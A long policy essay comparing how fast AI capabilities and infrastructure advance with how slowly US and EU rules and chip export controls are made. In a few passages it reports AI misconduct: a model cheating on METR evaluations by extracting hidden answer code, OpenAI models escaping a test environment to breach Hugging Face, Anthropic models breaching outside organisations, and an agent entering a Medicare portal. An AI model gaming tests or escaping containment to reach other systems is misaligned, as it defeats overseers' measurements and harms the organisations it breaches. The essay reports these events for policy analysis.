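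### How fast models change

The best-known measure of AI progress is the "time horizon" published by METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that the model should complete in half of its attempts. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of its more than 100 tasks, and records how long they take. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. A two-hour horizon does not mean that a model works for two hours, or that it can do everything a person can do in that time.

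METR originally estimated that horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. In early 2026 it revised its set of tasks and found much faster growth since 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the revision, put the new rate at tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, and predicted that progress would slow again in 2026 or 2027. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report by The Information that horizons were still doubling about every 3.6 months as of November, and that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

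Those figures come from METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). On the tasks METR used earlier in the year, it considered any result above 16 hours unreliable. Cheating also affects the measurements. In tests before the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) caught the model cheating more often than any public model it had run on the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The model's calculated horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts.

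The tasks are also tidier than most work, because each is self-contained and a computer can score the result. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that METR's chart therefore greatly overstates what models can do in real research. He relies on data that OpenAI and Google have released about their own staff's use of AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Even the October rates are below half, whereas METR's tests indicated that models could complete half of the tasks that would take a person about a week.

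Part of this gap arises because METR's human testers are new to each task, so they need longer than an employee who already knows the project. But Naam disputes the growth rate as well as the level. He finds that the length of real tasks OpenAI's agents could do with 80 per cent reliability grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. A regulator who relied on METR's doubling time might therefore overestimate how fast AI is improving at ordinary work. METR's trend may still be the better guide to some dangers, because an attacker can often keep retrying with a model that fails too often to be of much use to an employer, such as one that fails half the time.

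The most capable AI model changes often. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. The lead then changed 17 times, and the median time in first place was about seven weeks. These changes reflect how close the competitors are more than how fast they improve, since a tiny gain is enough to take first place. Still, if an official writes a rule that names the leading model, a different model will probably be the most capable two months later.

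### Data centres, power and chip plants

Physical infrastructure changes more slowly. Researchers who track AI supercomputers have found that the largest ones' power needs roughly double each year. Elon Musk's company xAI says it built the first part of Colossus, its Memphis site, in 122 days in 2024, inside an existing factory building. Sites built from the ground up usually take longer, often one to three years.

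Connecting to power takes longer than building most data centres. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that American power projects completed in 2023 had typically taken nearly five years from requesting a grid connection to starting operation. That figure is for power plants, and data centres may wait a shorter or longer time. Chip plants are also slow to build. TSMC began building its first plant in Arizona in 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024.

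These figures support Sastry and colleagues' point that governments have time to write rules for physical infrastructure. A rule that takes two years can still be in place before a chip plant opens or a new power station connects to the grid. It would have come too late for Colossus, which was built in less time than a single doubling takes under METR's older estimate. The slow pace of building chip plants and power stations also gives officials no extra time to deal with models that run on chips already installed.

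### How long American rules take

Besides giving notice and taking comments, a US agency has to estimate the costs and benefits of a significant rule and send drafts to the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs. If the final rule is "major", which usually means it affects the economy by $100 million a year or more, the Congressional Review Act requires a 60-day wait before it takes effect. A 60-day comment period and this wait add up to four months, not counting drafting. At the recent rate, METR's horizon doubles in about that time.

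Estimates of how long it takes to make a rule range from about one to four years, largely because researchers start counting at different points. The Cato Institute counted from the first published notice to the final rule and found a median of 401 days. About 46 per cent of the rules took less than a year, and about 11 per cent took more than five years. Cato concluded that delay was a problem in certain agencies, not across the whole government.

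Public Citizen, a consumer group that favours stronger regulation, started counting earlier, from when an agency first lists a planned rule on its public agenda. It found that economically significant rules took about 2.5 years on average, and almost four years at the Environmental Protection Agency, according to Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016). Rules that began with an extra round of early consultation took over four years. Agencies may consult early on rules they expect to be difficult, so the consultation itself may not be the cause of the delay. Safety+Health's *Public Citizen*, a news article on the group's findings, reports that the average rose to 3.8 years for rules completed in 2016. At that pace, a president who starts a rule on the first day in office will barely finish it in one term, and a successor may then drop it.

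The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found the longest times. In GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2009), sixteen rules chosen at random from selected agencies took about four years on average from the start of work, ranging from one year to nearly fourteen. GAO warned that its sample did not represent all agencies or all rules. The agencies had little data on the time or staff they spent on each rule, which made it hard to evaluate how much each requirement slowed them down. But officials said that two long-standing laws took more resources than the requirements added since 2003: the Paperwork Reduction Act, which governs how agencies collect information from the public, and the Regulatory Flexibility Act, which makes them study a rule's effects on small organisations.

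Agencies can skip the proposal and the advance comments if they find "good cause", meaning that these steps would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. They seldom do this for major rules. According to GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026), agencies issued 1,177 major rules between January 2013 and January 2025, of which 128, or 11 per cent, were interim or direct final rules issued without a prior proposal. A direct final rule covers uncontroversial matters and takes effect unless someone objects. Of the 116 interim rules, 82 cited good cause, and most of the others relied on another legal exception. Agencies issued between two and ten major rules a year without a prior proposal outside the pandemic, and during it they issued 55 in response to Covid-19.

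The 2026 figures suggest that agencies can move quickly when they agree that they face an emergency, and can still consult the public. Agencies asked for comments afterwards on 99 per cent of the interim rules and received some on 94 per cent. GAO did not judge whether the agencies' reasons for haste were sound, so its figures don't show how often the haste was necessary. Congress exempted most of the work of BIS, which writes the chip controls, from these procedures, so a long wait for a chip rule must have some other explanation.

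### The European Union's AI Act

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. During negotiations, the European Parliament and the member states' governments had to add rules for general-purpose models, which had since become prominent. The act entered into force on 1 August 2024, as Cooley notes, more than three years after the proposal. Its duties applied in stages, and those for "high-risk" systems, such as software used in hiring or medical devices, were to start on 2 August 2026.

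Legislators moved the start date of these duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into products, according to Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the amending law, the AI Omnibus, was signed on 8 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the duties would otherwise have applied. Companies will therefore have to meet the duties for stand-alone systems more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed them, and those for products more than seven years after.

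This time included two years that the act gave companies to prepare for the high-risk duties. The Commission justified postponing those duties partly by citing delays in the technical standards companies needed. Writing those standards requires experts, so a shortage of experts or a lack of agreement can delay a law after it passes. The same legislators acted faster when a deadline forced them to. The Omnibus, which postponed the duties, became law about eight months after the Commission proposed it in November 2025. Legislators could presumably update some of the duties just as quickly if they agreed.

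The durations compare as follows.

| What changes or gets done | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A model's stay at the top of Epoch AI's index | About 7 weeks | Median since February 2024, The Decoder |
| Time horizon of frontier models | Doubles every 3.6 to 7 months | Recent and older estimates, Faisal and *METR Time Horizons* |
| Power needs of the largest AI supercomputers | Double about every 12 months | Estimates by researchers who track them |
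| First part of xAI's Colossus | About 4 months | xAI's figure, in an existing building |
| US grid connection for a power project | Nearly 5 years | Typical project completed in 2023 |
| TSMC's first Arizona chip plant | About 3½ years | Start of building to volume production |
| US rule, from first notice to final text | About 13 months | Median, Cato Institute |
| Economically significant US rule, from first listing | About 2½ years | Public Citizen's average, Legal Planet |
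| US rule, from the start of work | About 4 years | Average of 16 cases, GAO |
| EU AI Act, from proposal to entry into force | 3 years 3 months | April 2021 to August 2024 |
| EU AI Act, from proposal to high-risk duties | 6 years 7 months, or 7 years 3 months for products | After the 2026 delay |

### Thirty-seven months between two chip rules

In October 2023, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) barred exports of advanced chips to third countries when the chips were "for an entity" with headquarters in China. According to the National Law Review, the rule did not expressly address whether this covered chips that stayed in, say, Malaysia while a Chinese company rented time on them. BIS posted a rule on such remote access on 16 November 2026, about 37 months later.

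Estimates of growth over that period depend heavily on the measure and doubling rate used. If METR's horizon doubles every four months, it doubled about nine times, which multiplied it by about 512. At the older rate of seven months, it doubled about five times, which multiplied it by about 32. The power needs of the largest AI supercomputers, which double each year, doubled about three times, which multiplied them by about 8.

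This calculation illustrates the delay but does not measure the harm it caused. The four-month rate describes progress since 2024, so it fits the first months badly. More importantly, the nine doublings do not show how much computing power Chinese companies rented, what they trained with it, or what they would have done without it. The harm could have been large or small however fast the technology advanced.

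Slow procedure also explains little of the 37-month delay, since BIS did not have to wait for public comments. Most of the delay came from deciding what to do and then, after an election, deciding again. BIS issued its first response, the AI Diffusion Rule, after 15 months. Four months later the next administration declined to enforce it, and the replacement took another 18 months. Officials had the legal means to act and at least a rough idea of the problem. By then the practice was publicly known. The National Law Review describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand had risen into the top ten importers of AI chips.

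BIS now maintains that the 2023 rule always covered rented chips. If so, the government took three years to tell companies what an existing rule meant, and a faster rulemaking procedure could not have fixed that delay.

### When governments learned of the 2026 incidents

In some emergencies, the delay comes before anyone in government can make a decision. On 18 June 2026, an AI agent gained access to a Medicare portal, part of the federal health-insurance programme for older Americans. The government was told on 10 September, 84 days later. Until then, officials could not have used even their fastest powers, although the system was the government's own.

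The public learned of OpenAI's incident much sooner, because the victim noticed it. OpenAI later dated the intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to 11–13 July, and Hugging Face announced a breach on 16 July. Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models were responsible. The models had escaped from a test environment, and nobody had told them to attack. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and began to contain it before learning its source.

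Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached outside organisations during tests that went back to April. In September, Google confirmed an incident that had happened in May. In both cases, at least three months passed between the earliest event and the company's public statement.

These dates measure different delays. For the Medicare portal, the later date is when the government was told. For the others, it is when the company went public, and officials may have heard privately before then. The dates also leave out when each company first noticed the incident. Most reporting duties start only when a company becomes aware of an incident, so they would help if it knew at once and kept quiet for three months. They cannot shorten the time it takes to notice, so a company that took three months to find a breach and reported it the next day needs better monitoring.

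The delays are fairly short when measured in METR's doubling times. Eighty-four days is less than one doubling, compared with nine for the chip rule. A delay of that length would hardly matter in a multi-year rulemaking, but it is very late for an official responding to an intrusion, who has to protect systems, preserve evidence and warn others who might be exposed. These steps are worth most in the first hours or days.

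Officials learned of the flaw in Anthropic's model more directly, because Amazon had found it and Amazon's chief executive had access to the White House. A small company that found the same flaw might have taken much longer to get officials' attention.

### Staff, budgets and access

Officials need money and staff to assess the information they receive. Early figures give an idea of the scale on which governments began. BIS had about $191 million in the 2024 fiscal year to run all export controls, from firearms to chips. In the same year, Congress allotted up to $10 million to the US AI Safety Institute, which became CAISI. Britain gave £100 million in 2023 to the taskforce that grew into its AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models. The European Commission planned in 2024 to employ more than 140 people at its AI Office, which oversees the most capable models under the AI Act.

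These figures are old, and they are hard to compare because they cover different tasks and periods. They are also small next to what the companies spend. OpenAI reports that in October 2026, a researcher at the 90th percentile of coding-agent use among its researchers used $23,000 worth a day at list prices. At that rate, one researcher would use up the US institute's $10 million in about fourteen months. The usage costs OpenAI less than list prices, but a public office would have to pay close to list prices for the same tools.

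Even specialists struggle to keep up with new models. METR says that one time-horizon evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, because its staff have to set up the model, complete about a thousand runs, repair broken tasks and check by hand for cheating. After updating its tracker on 8 May 2026, METR still listed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, xAI's Grok 4.3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a published horizon, and it said that it could not promise full coverage with its limited capacity. One to two weeks is shorter than a rulemaking, but it is a good part of the seven weeks that a leading model typically stays in front.

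Lack of access can limit oversight more than lack of staff time. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They concluded that development there was, very roughly, twice as fast as in previous years, as measured by scores on well-specified tests, and that most of the gain came from AI itself. Outsiders could not check this properly because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster.

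METR had negotiated the right to disclose that redactions had taken place and whether its findings depended on them, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing. It had less freedom with GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its account of that evaluation before publication. Such terms may be reasonable where trade secrets are involved, but an evaluator that depends on a company's permission cannot settle a dispute with that company as a court or regulator could. Mother Jones contrasts the arrangement with bank examiners, who work to stricter standards of independence. A bank cannot dismiss its examiners, whereas METR's access depends on company policy.

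Governments have also often depended on companies' permission to test models. CAISI tested models by agreement with their developers, and the British institute has relied on companies for access before release. Government pressure can widen that access. According to Spencer Fane, when the Commerce Department lifted its restrictions on Anthropic's models, the company agreed to give the government access to its frontier models before release and to set aside computing power for joint research. CAISI also confirmed that Anthropic's new safeguard worked. The agreement bound only Anthropic, so officials gained no right to the same access at other companies. The EU's AI Office has a firmer legal basis because the AI Act lets it demand information, but it still needs people who can interpret it.

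### Which limit is tightest

Different things limited how quickly governments acted in the cases above. Ordinary procedure slows most American rules and accounts for much of the AI Act's timetable. Even so, the Commerce Department sent a letter to Anthropic within days, and BIS put a chip rule into force three days after posting it. In the Medicare portal case, late information delayed a response that the law already allowed. In the case of rented chips, officials had the power to act and much of the information, but still took three years.

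Another chip case fits the same pattern. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises New York Times reporting on Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that US officials suspected of helping to supply restricted chips to China. Commerce Department agents investigated it for months, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the case then went to the Justice Department in late 2025. Commerce restricted exports to Megaspeed on 23 November 2026, about a year later and less than four weeks after the Times published its first story. A Commerce spokesman said that the department had followed proper procedure. If so, the procedure allowed a long delay that was not due to a comment period. Too few investigators, caution about evidence or political reluctance could have caused it.

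Staff shortages are the hardest of these limits to demonstrate because outsiders can mistake their effects for other problems. An understaffed office writes rules slowly, which looks like cumbersome procedure, and misses warning signs, which looks like a lack of information. For instance, the administration missed its own 1 August deadline to develop a way to identify the models it wanted to review, but outsiders cannot tell from the missed deadline alone whether the agencies lacked experts or could not agree.

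Better records could distinguish between these explanations. For each incident, a government could publish when it happened, when the company noticed, when officials learned of it, when they decided what to do and when the measure took effect. A long gap before officials learned of it would point to poor monitoring or late reporting. If they learned early but took months to decide, the likely causes would be too few staff or political disagreement. A long gap between a decision and its effect would point to slow procedures. GAO similarly recommended in 2009 that several agencies track their rulemaking progress against their own milestones.

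The evidence would be stronger if only one limit changed at a time. If CAISI or BIS hired many more specialists under unchanged law and its decisions came no sooner, staffing was probably not the main problem. Similarly, if a new reporting duty led companies to report incidents within days and officials still took months to respond, slow official responses would be a further cause of delay that late reporting had hidden. The two chip cases suggest that export controls have this problem, because officials had at least a rough idea of what was happening long before they acted. The 2026 intrusions do not show whether the same is true for AI agents, because it is unclear how quickly officials responded once they knew.

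## Controls on advanced chips and rented computing power

The US government has firmer legal control over chips than over any other part of AI infrastructure. Since August 2022 it has used that control to keep computing power from Chinese developers, first through letters to individual companies and later through rules for all exporters. The controls could stay in force and still fail if Chinese developers get computing power some other way or if officials license its sale.

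### From letters to rules

On 26 August 2022, the US government told Nvidia by letter that it now needed a licence to sell its A100 chip, or the forthcoming H100, to China or Russia. AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, received a similar letter. Six weeks later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the restriction into an interim final rule that applied to all exporters. Most later controls amend that rule.

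| Date | Instrument | What it did | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Is-informed letters to Nvidia and AMD | Required licences for their best data-centre chips | BIS wrote the restriction into the October rule |
| October 2022 | Interim final rule | Required every exporter to have a licence for advanced chips bound for China | Still the basis of the controls, after many amendments |
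| October 2023 | Interim final rule | Tightened the technical limits and covered Chinese-headquartered companies abroad | In force |
| January 2025 | Interim final rule (AI Diffusion Rule) | Set up worldwide licensing | BIS declined to enforce it from May 2025 and formally rescinded it in November 2026 |
| April 2025 | Letter to Nvidia | Required a licence for the H20, a chip made for China | The administration agreed in July to grant licences |
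| December 2025 | Presidential announcement | Opened sales of the stronger H200 to approved Chinese buyers | BIS made it a rule in January 2026 |
| January 2026 | Final rule | Ended the presumption against licences for chips of that class | In force |
| November 2026 | Interim final rule | Restricted remote access through foreign data centres | In force since 19 November |

The October 2022 rule covered a chip only if it exceeded limits on both processing speed and how fast it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its existing chips with slower connections, and legally sold them in China. A year later, BIS dropped the connection limit and added a limit on processing power per unit of chip area. Nvidia then designed the H20, which fell just below the new limits but had fast memory, which is useful for running models. Publishing thresholds, as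 critics of secret standards ask, therefore has a drawback, because it shows engineers exactly how good a chip they may sell.

Officials kept using letters even after they had issued a rule. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) was open for comment until 18 December 2023 and due to take effect on 17 November. But on 23 October the government informed Nvidia that the new requirement already applied to its data-centre chips. BIS also used an interim final rule for the next large round of restrictions, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024).

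BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the AI Diffusion Rule, was the most ambitious of the series. BIS would have presumed in favour of granting licences until a country had received its allotted quantity of chips, and refused them after that, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to start complying with most of the rule, BIS announced that it would not enforce it. Some accounts wrongly date the rescission to that announcement. The rule had absorbed some of BIS's older guidance, so companies could not tell which parts still applied during the long wait for the formal rescission, according to Morrison Foerster.

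The administration began requiring a licence for sales of the H20 in April 2025, then agreed in July to grant licences. In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from licensed sales. Lau and colleagues recount that in December, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the administration agreed to allow sales of the H200. The H200 is nearly seven times as powerful as the H20 on the measure BIS uses.

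BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) turned that concession into law. For certain chips, officials would now judge each application on its merits instead of presuming against it. Under the conditions in the Federal Register text (2026), a product's shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of what its maker has shipped to American customers, the buyer must screen out unauthorised remote users, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips.

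The licence requirement has lasted more than four years and survived a change of president. It is general, published and based on a statute, so it meets the tests for a durable rule. But how much it restricts sales depends on how strictly officials review applications. BIS can go from nearly banning sales to allowing them by changing its review policy, while leaving the licence requirement in place.

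### How the remote-access rule works

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts chip rental abroad by controlling the hardware. A company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer an advanced chip if it knows the chip is going to a data centre that provides a "significant" volume of computing power to restricted companies. The data centre can be in any foreign country. Restricted companies are those with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. Lawyers call this an end-use test because the need for a licence depends on how the chip will be used.

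BIS defines the threshold in units of total processing performance, or TPP. The formula takes the number of multiply-and-add operations a chip can perform at its peak, in trillions a second, doubles it because each one counts as two operations, and multiplies the result by the length in bits of the numbers involved:

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add operations per second × bit length

An H100 can perform about 494.75 trillion of these operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 494.75 × 16, or 15,832. On 8-bit numbers it works twice as fast, which gives the same score. The rule applies when a data centre gives restricted companies access to more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,832 gives 757.96, so it takes 758 H100s to exceed the threshold. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) cites TechCrunch's rounder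 figure of about 750. It takes fewer of the newer chips. The National Law Review calculates that 334 of Nvidia's B200 chips are enough, or 223 B300s, which fit into four racks.

That is a small cluster for frontier training. If 758 H100s ran at 30 per cent of their peak speed, the rate Sastry and colleagues assumed, they would perform about 7 × 10²⁴ operations a year and take nearly three years to match the computation used to train GPT-4, a 2023 model. The threshold is also less than half of what the Diffusion Rule would have let a single customer import each year without a licence. It will therefore affect data centres that only run models for Chinese customers, as well as those that could train one.

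A low threshold makes it harder to divide a large job into small ones. BIS also adds together "linked data centres", separate sites that share resources and workloads as one system, including over digital connections. A Chinese developer might still rent 700 chips from each of several unrelated operators. But to train one model on all of them, the developer would have to connect them, which could make the sites count as linked.

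Companies that sell chips do much of the enforcement. A seller must obtain the checks a data centre has made on its customers, including who directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre refuses or cannot supply enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the rule also covers customers from other countries who train models for a Chinese company. Even when no licence is needed, the seller must warn the buyer that one may be needed later, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). These duties give BIS, which has a small budget, many more people to check customers. But sellers are not neutral, because they lose revenue when they turn a buyer away.

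A data centre's owner or operator also needs a licence if the centre starts serving restricted companies above the threshold with chips it already has, according to another client note in the National Law Review (2026). Operators that were already doing so have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence "or face future export restrictions".

BIS exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in an online shop, if the exporter reports the arrangement. The rule does not cover data centres in the United States, because chips installed there have not been exported. It would therefore not stop a Chinese company that loses its rented chips in Malaysia from renting the same chips in Virginia.

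A separate provision requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the chips will be used for. BIS chose these countries because it sees a higher risk of chips being diverted there. Recipients with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports on the products, quantities and end users. Amazon can therefore keep equipping a data centre in Singapore while a local competitor has to apply for a licence. Holland & Knight also list the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for pre-approved companies, but BIS's summary names only the other five countries.

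WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the new rule also provides for is-informed letters, so BIS now has a general rule but can still act against one company at a time.

### Whether BIS has authority over rented chips

BIS long held that renting out computing power was not an export, because a cloud company ships nothing to its customer. It issued an opinion saying so in January 2009 and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). WilmerHale adds that BIS had pressed Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently assuming it needed a new statute. The bill would let the Commerce Department license remote access that could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The House passed it, but it has not become law.

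BIS now calls the remote-access control "a logical extension of existing controls". It has a reasonable case for new shipments, because the Export Control Reform Act lets it control items according to their end use, and a chip on its way to a foreign data centre is an item. Its case is less certain for chips already installed abroad. BIS treats a switch to a prohibited use as a "transfer (in-country)", which its regulations define to include a change of end use within a foreign country. Critics can reply that the chip is in the same rack with the same owner, and that only the rental contract is new, which BIS said for years it did not regulate. WilmerHale also notes that BIS does not identify which prohibition the licences for existing operators would lift.

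The most doubtful claim BIS now makes is that the words "for an entity" in the October 2023 rule always covered a data centre whose main remote user, with more than half of its computing power, was a company headquartered in China. BIS invites companies that broke the rule on this reading to report themselves. Morrison Foerster call these assertions about earlier deployments "contestable". A company that relied on the published opinions of 2009 and 2014 had good reason to think it was acting lawfully.

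A court may not settle the matter soon, because companies have few grounds to sue BIS and those with the most money at stake depend on it for licences. Support within the government is also uneven. In its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. WilmerHale take this wording as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule. BIS's next leaders may be less committed to it than the officials who wrote it.

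### Smuggling estimates and Megaspeed

There is no official count of smuggled chips. In 2025, researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, used public reports to estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is very wide because it has to account for smuggling that nobody has reported. Criminal cases give firmer but much smaller numbers, which are a minimum because they cover only smugglers who were caught. In December 2025, US prosecutors described a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. At around $30,000 each, that would be a little over 5,000 chips.

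Trade records offer another way to track chips, but import records can show only that chips arrived in a country, not whether they stayed there. The Megaspeed case illustrates this limit. Bloomberg used trade records to calculate that the Singapore company had bought about $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia equipment. NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal* repeats that figure and cites a report that Megaspeed rented much of the equipment to the Chinese company Alibaba. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites other press reports that put Megaspeed's deals with Nvidia at $12 billion.

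That gap matters to the legal case. If Megaspeed sent chips on to China, it broke the export rules on any reading. If the chips stayed in Southeast Asia and Alibaba used them over a network, most lawyers would have called the arrangement lawful before November 2026. On BIS's new reading of the 2023 rule, it would already have been unlawful if Alibaba used more than half of a data centre's computing power.

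US authorities began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. Investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no sell" list the following month, according to a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments summarised in Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). Nvidia thus stopped selling to Megaspeed about seventeen months before the government restricted exports to it. BIS then placed Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List, a published list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. It will presume against granting them one. BIS based the listing on a "significant risk" of diversion. It did not find that any diversion had taken place, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). Prosecutors have not charged Megaspeed,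 which denies wrongdoing. Alibaba has called the listing of its Singapore unit, Apex Enterprise Solutions, "erroneous".

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argues that the listing does little. BIS left out the Footnote 4 designation, which extends an Entity List restriction to many goods made abroad with American technology, and TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan. But Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* says a separate rule already brings advanced chips under US control wherever they are made, so the presumption of denial still applies to them. If so, the gap covers only less powerful chips. Malaysia has said it will tell its data centres not to host or serve any of the seven companies. That may affect existing equipment more than the American listing does, since the listing mainly blocks new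 purchases.

### Chinese chips and cheaper training

Chinese developers can also do without American chips, or get more out of the ones they have. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, could make no more than 200,000 of them that year. In September 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026. Kessler gave his estimate while defending the controls, and Huawei's figure was a target, so neither is a count of finished chips.

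Huawei obtained some of its supply by evading export controls. In 2025 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, cited officials who said that TSMC had made more than two million pieces of silicon for Huawei's AI chips, ordered through other companies. BIS responded with stricter checks on foundries' customers, which it revised in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). The November 2026 rule goes further by removing two of the ways a foundry could show that an advanced chip is not a restricted data-centre chip when the designer is Chinese or based in one of the five added countries. Counting the TSMC silicon as "domestic" would overstate how far Chinese factories have replaced foreign ones.

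The US government approved sales on a larger scale than Huawei's plan. Licensing records released by a House committee chairman in November 2026 showed that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to Lau and colleagues. If all of them were as fast as an H200, they would have had nearly twice the processing power of 600,000 Huawei 910Cs and more than 1,100 times the remote-access threshold. None had shipped by May, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China. The lack of shipments does not show that American policy kept the chips out, because US officials had approved the sales and Chinese regulators had been pressing their own companies to buy domestic chips since 2025.

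Better training methods reduce the number of chips a developer needs. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of language model performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. If that rate had held from the October 2022 rule to the November 2026 one, the same performance would have needed about one-seventieth of the computing power. The 758 H100s would take nearly three years to repeat GPT-4's original training, but with these better methods they could match its performance after about two weeks. The estimate is rough and the rate may have changed, but it suggests that even a cluster below the threshold can now train a model that matches the frontier models of 2023.

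The gap between American and Chinese models is harder to interpret, because nobody knows how Chinese developers would have done with unlimited chips. Epoch AI estimated around the end of 2025 that Chinese models had been about seven months behind the American frontier on average since 2023, and that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best models of any kind. Defenders of the controls can argue that the Chinese lag would have been shorter without them, and critics that seven months is a small lead after three years of restrictions. The estimates also don't measure how many customers a developer can serve, which depends heavily on its chip supply even when its best model is good.

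### Location verification and the pending chip bills

One proposal against smuggling is to verify where chips are. One version uses network delay: a trusted server at a known place sends a challenge to a chip, which signs a reply with a secret key stored inside it, and the server measures the round trip. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres. A server in Singapore could use this to show that a chip was not in mainland China. Slow networks can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but it can seem closer only if someone extracts the key or tampers with the server.

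Location verification would be less useful in northern Thailand, which is close to China. A chip that stops responding may have been smuggled, switched off or broken. Verification also cannot identify who is using a chip, so it would have shown whether Megaspeed's chips were in Malaysia, but not whether Alibaba was renting them.

The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have such a safeguard. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement and lets it choose among several mechanisms, including software and "periodic" inspections. Rehman, who says she has no legal training, objects that an operator could move chips before an inspection it expects. She is right that expected inspections are easier to prepare for,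 but the department could choose to make its visits random. Nvidia and other companies had argued that tracking was untested and perhaps infeasible. At the end of November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require some foreign cloud customers to use its own software, which can report where processors are.

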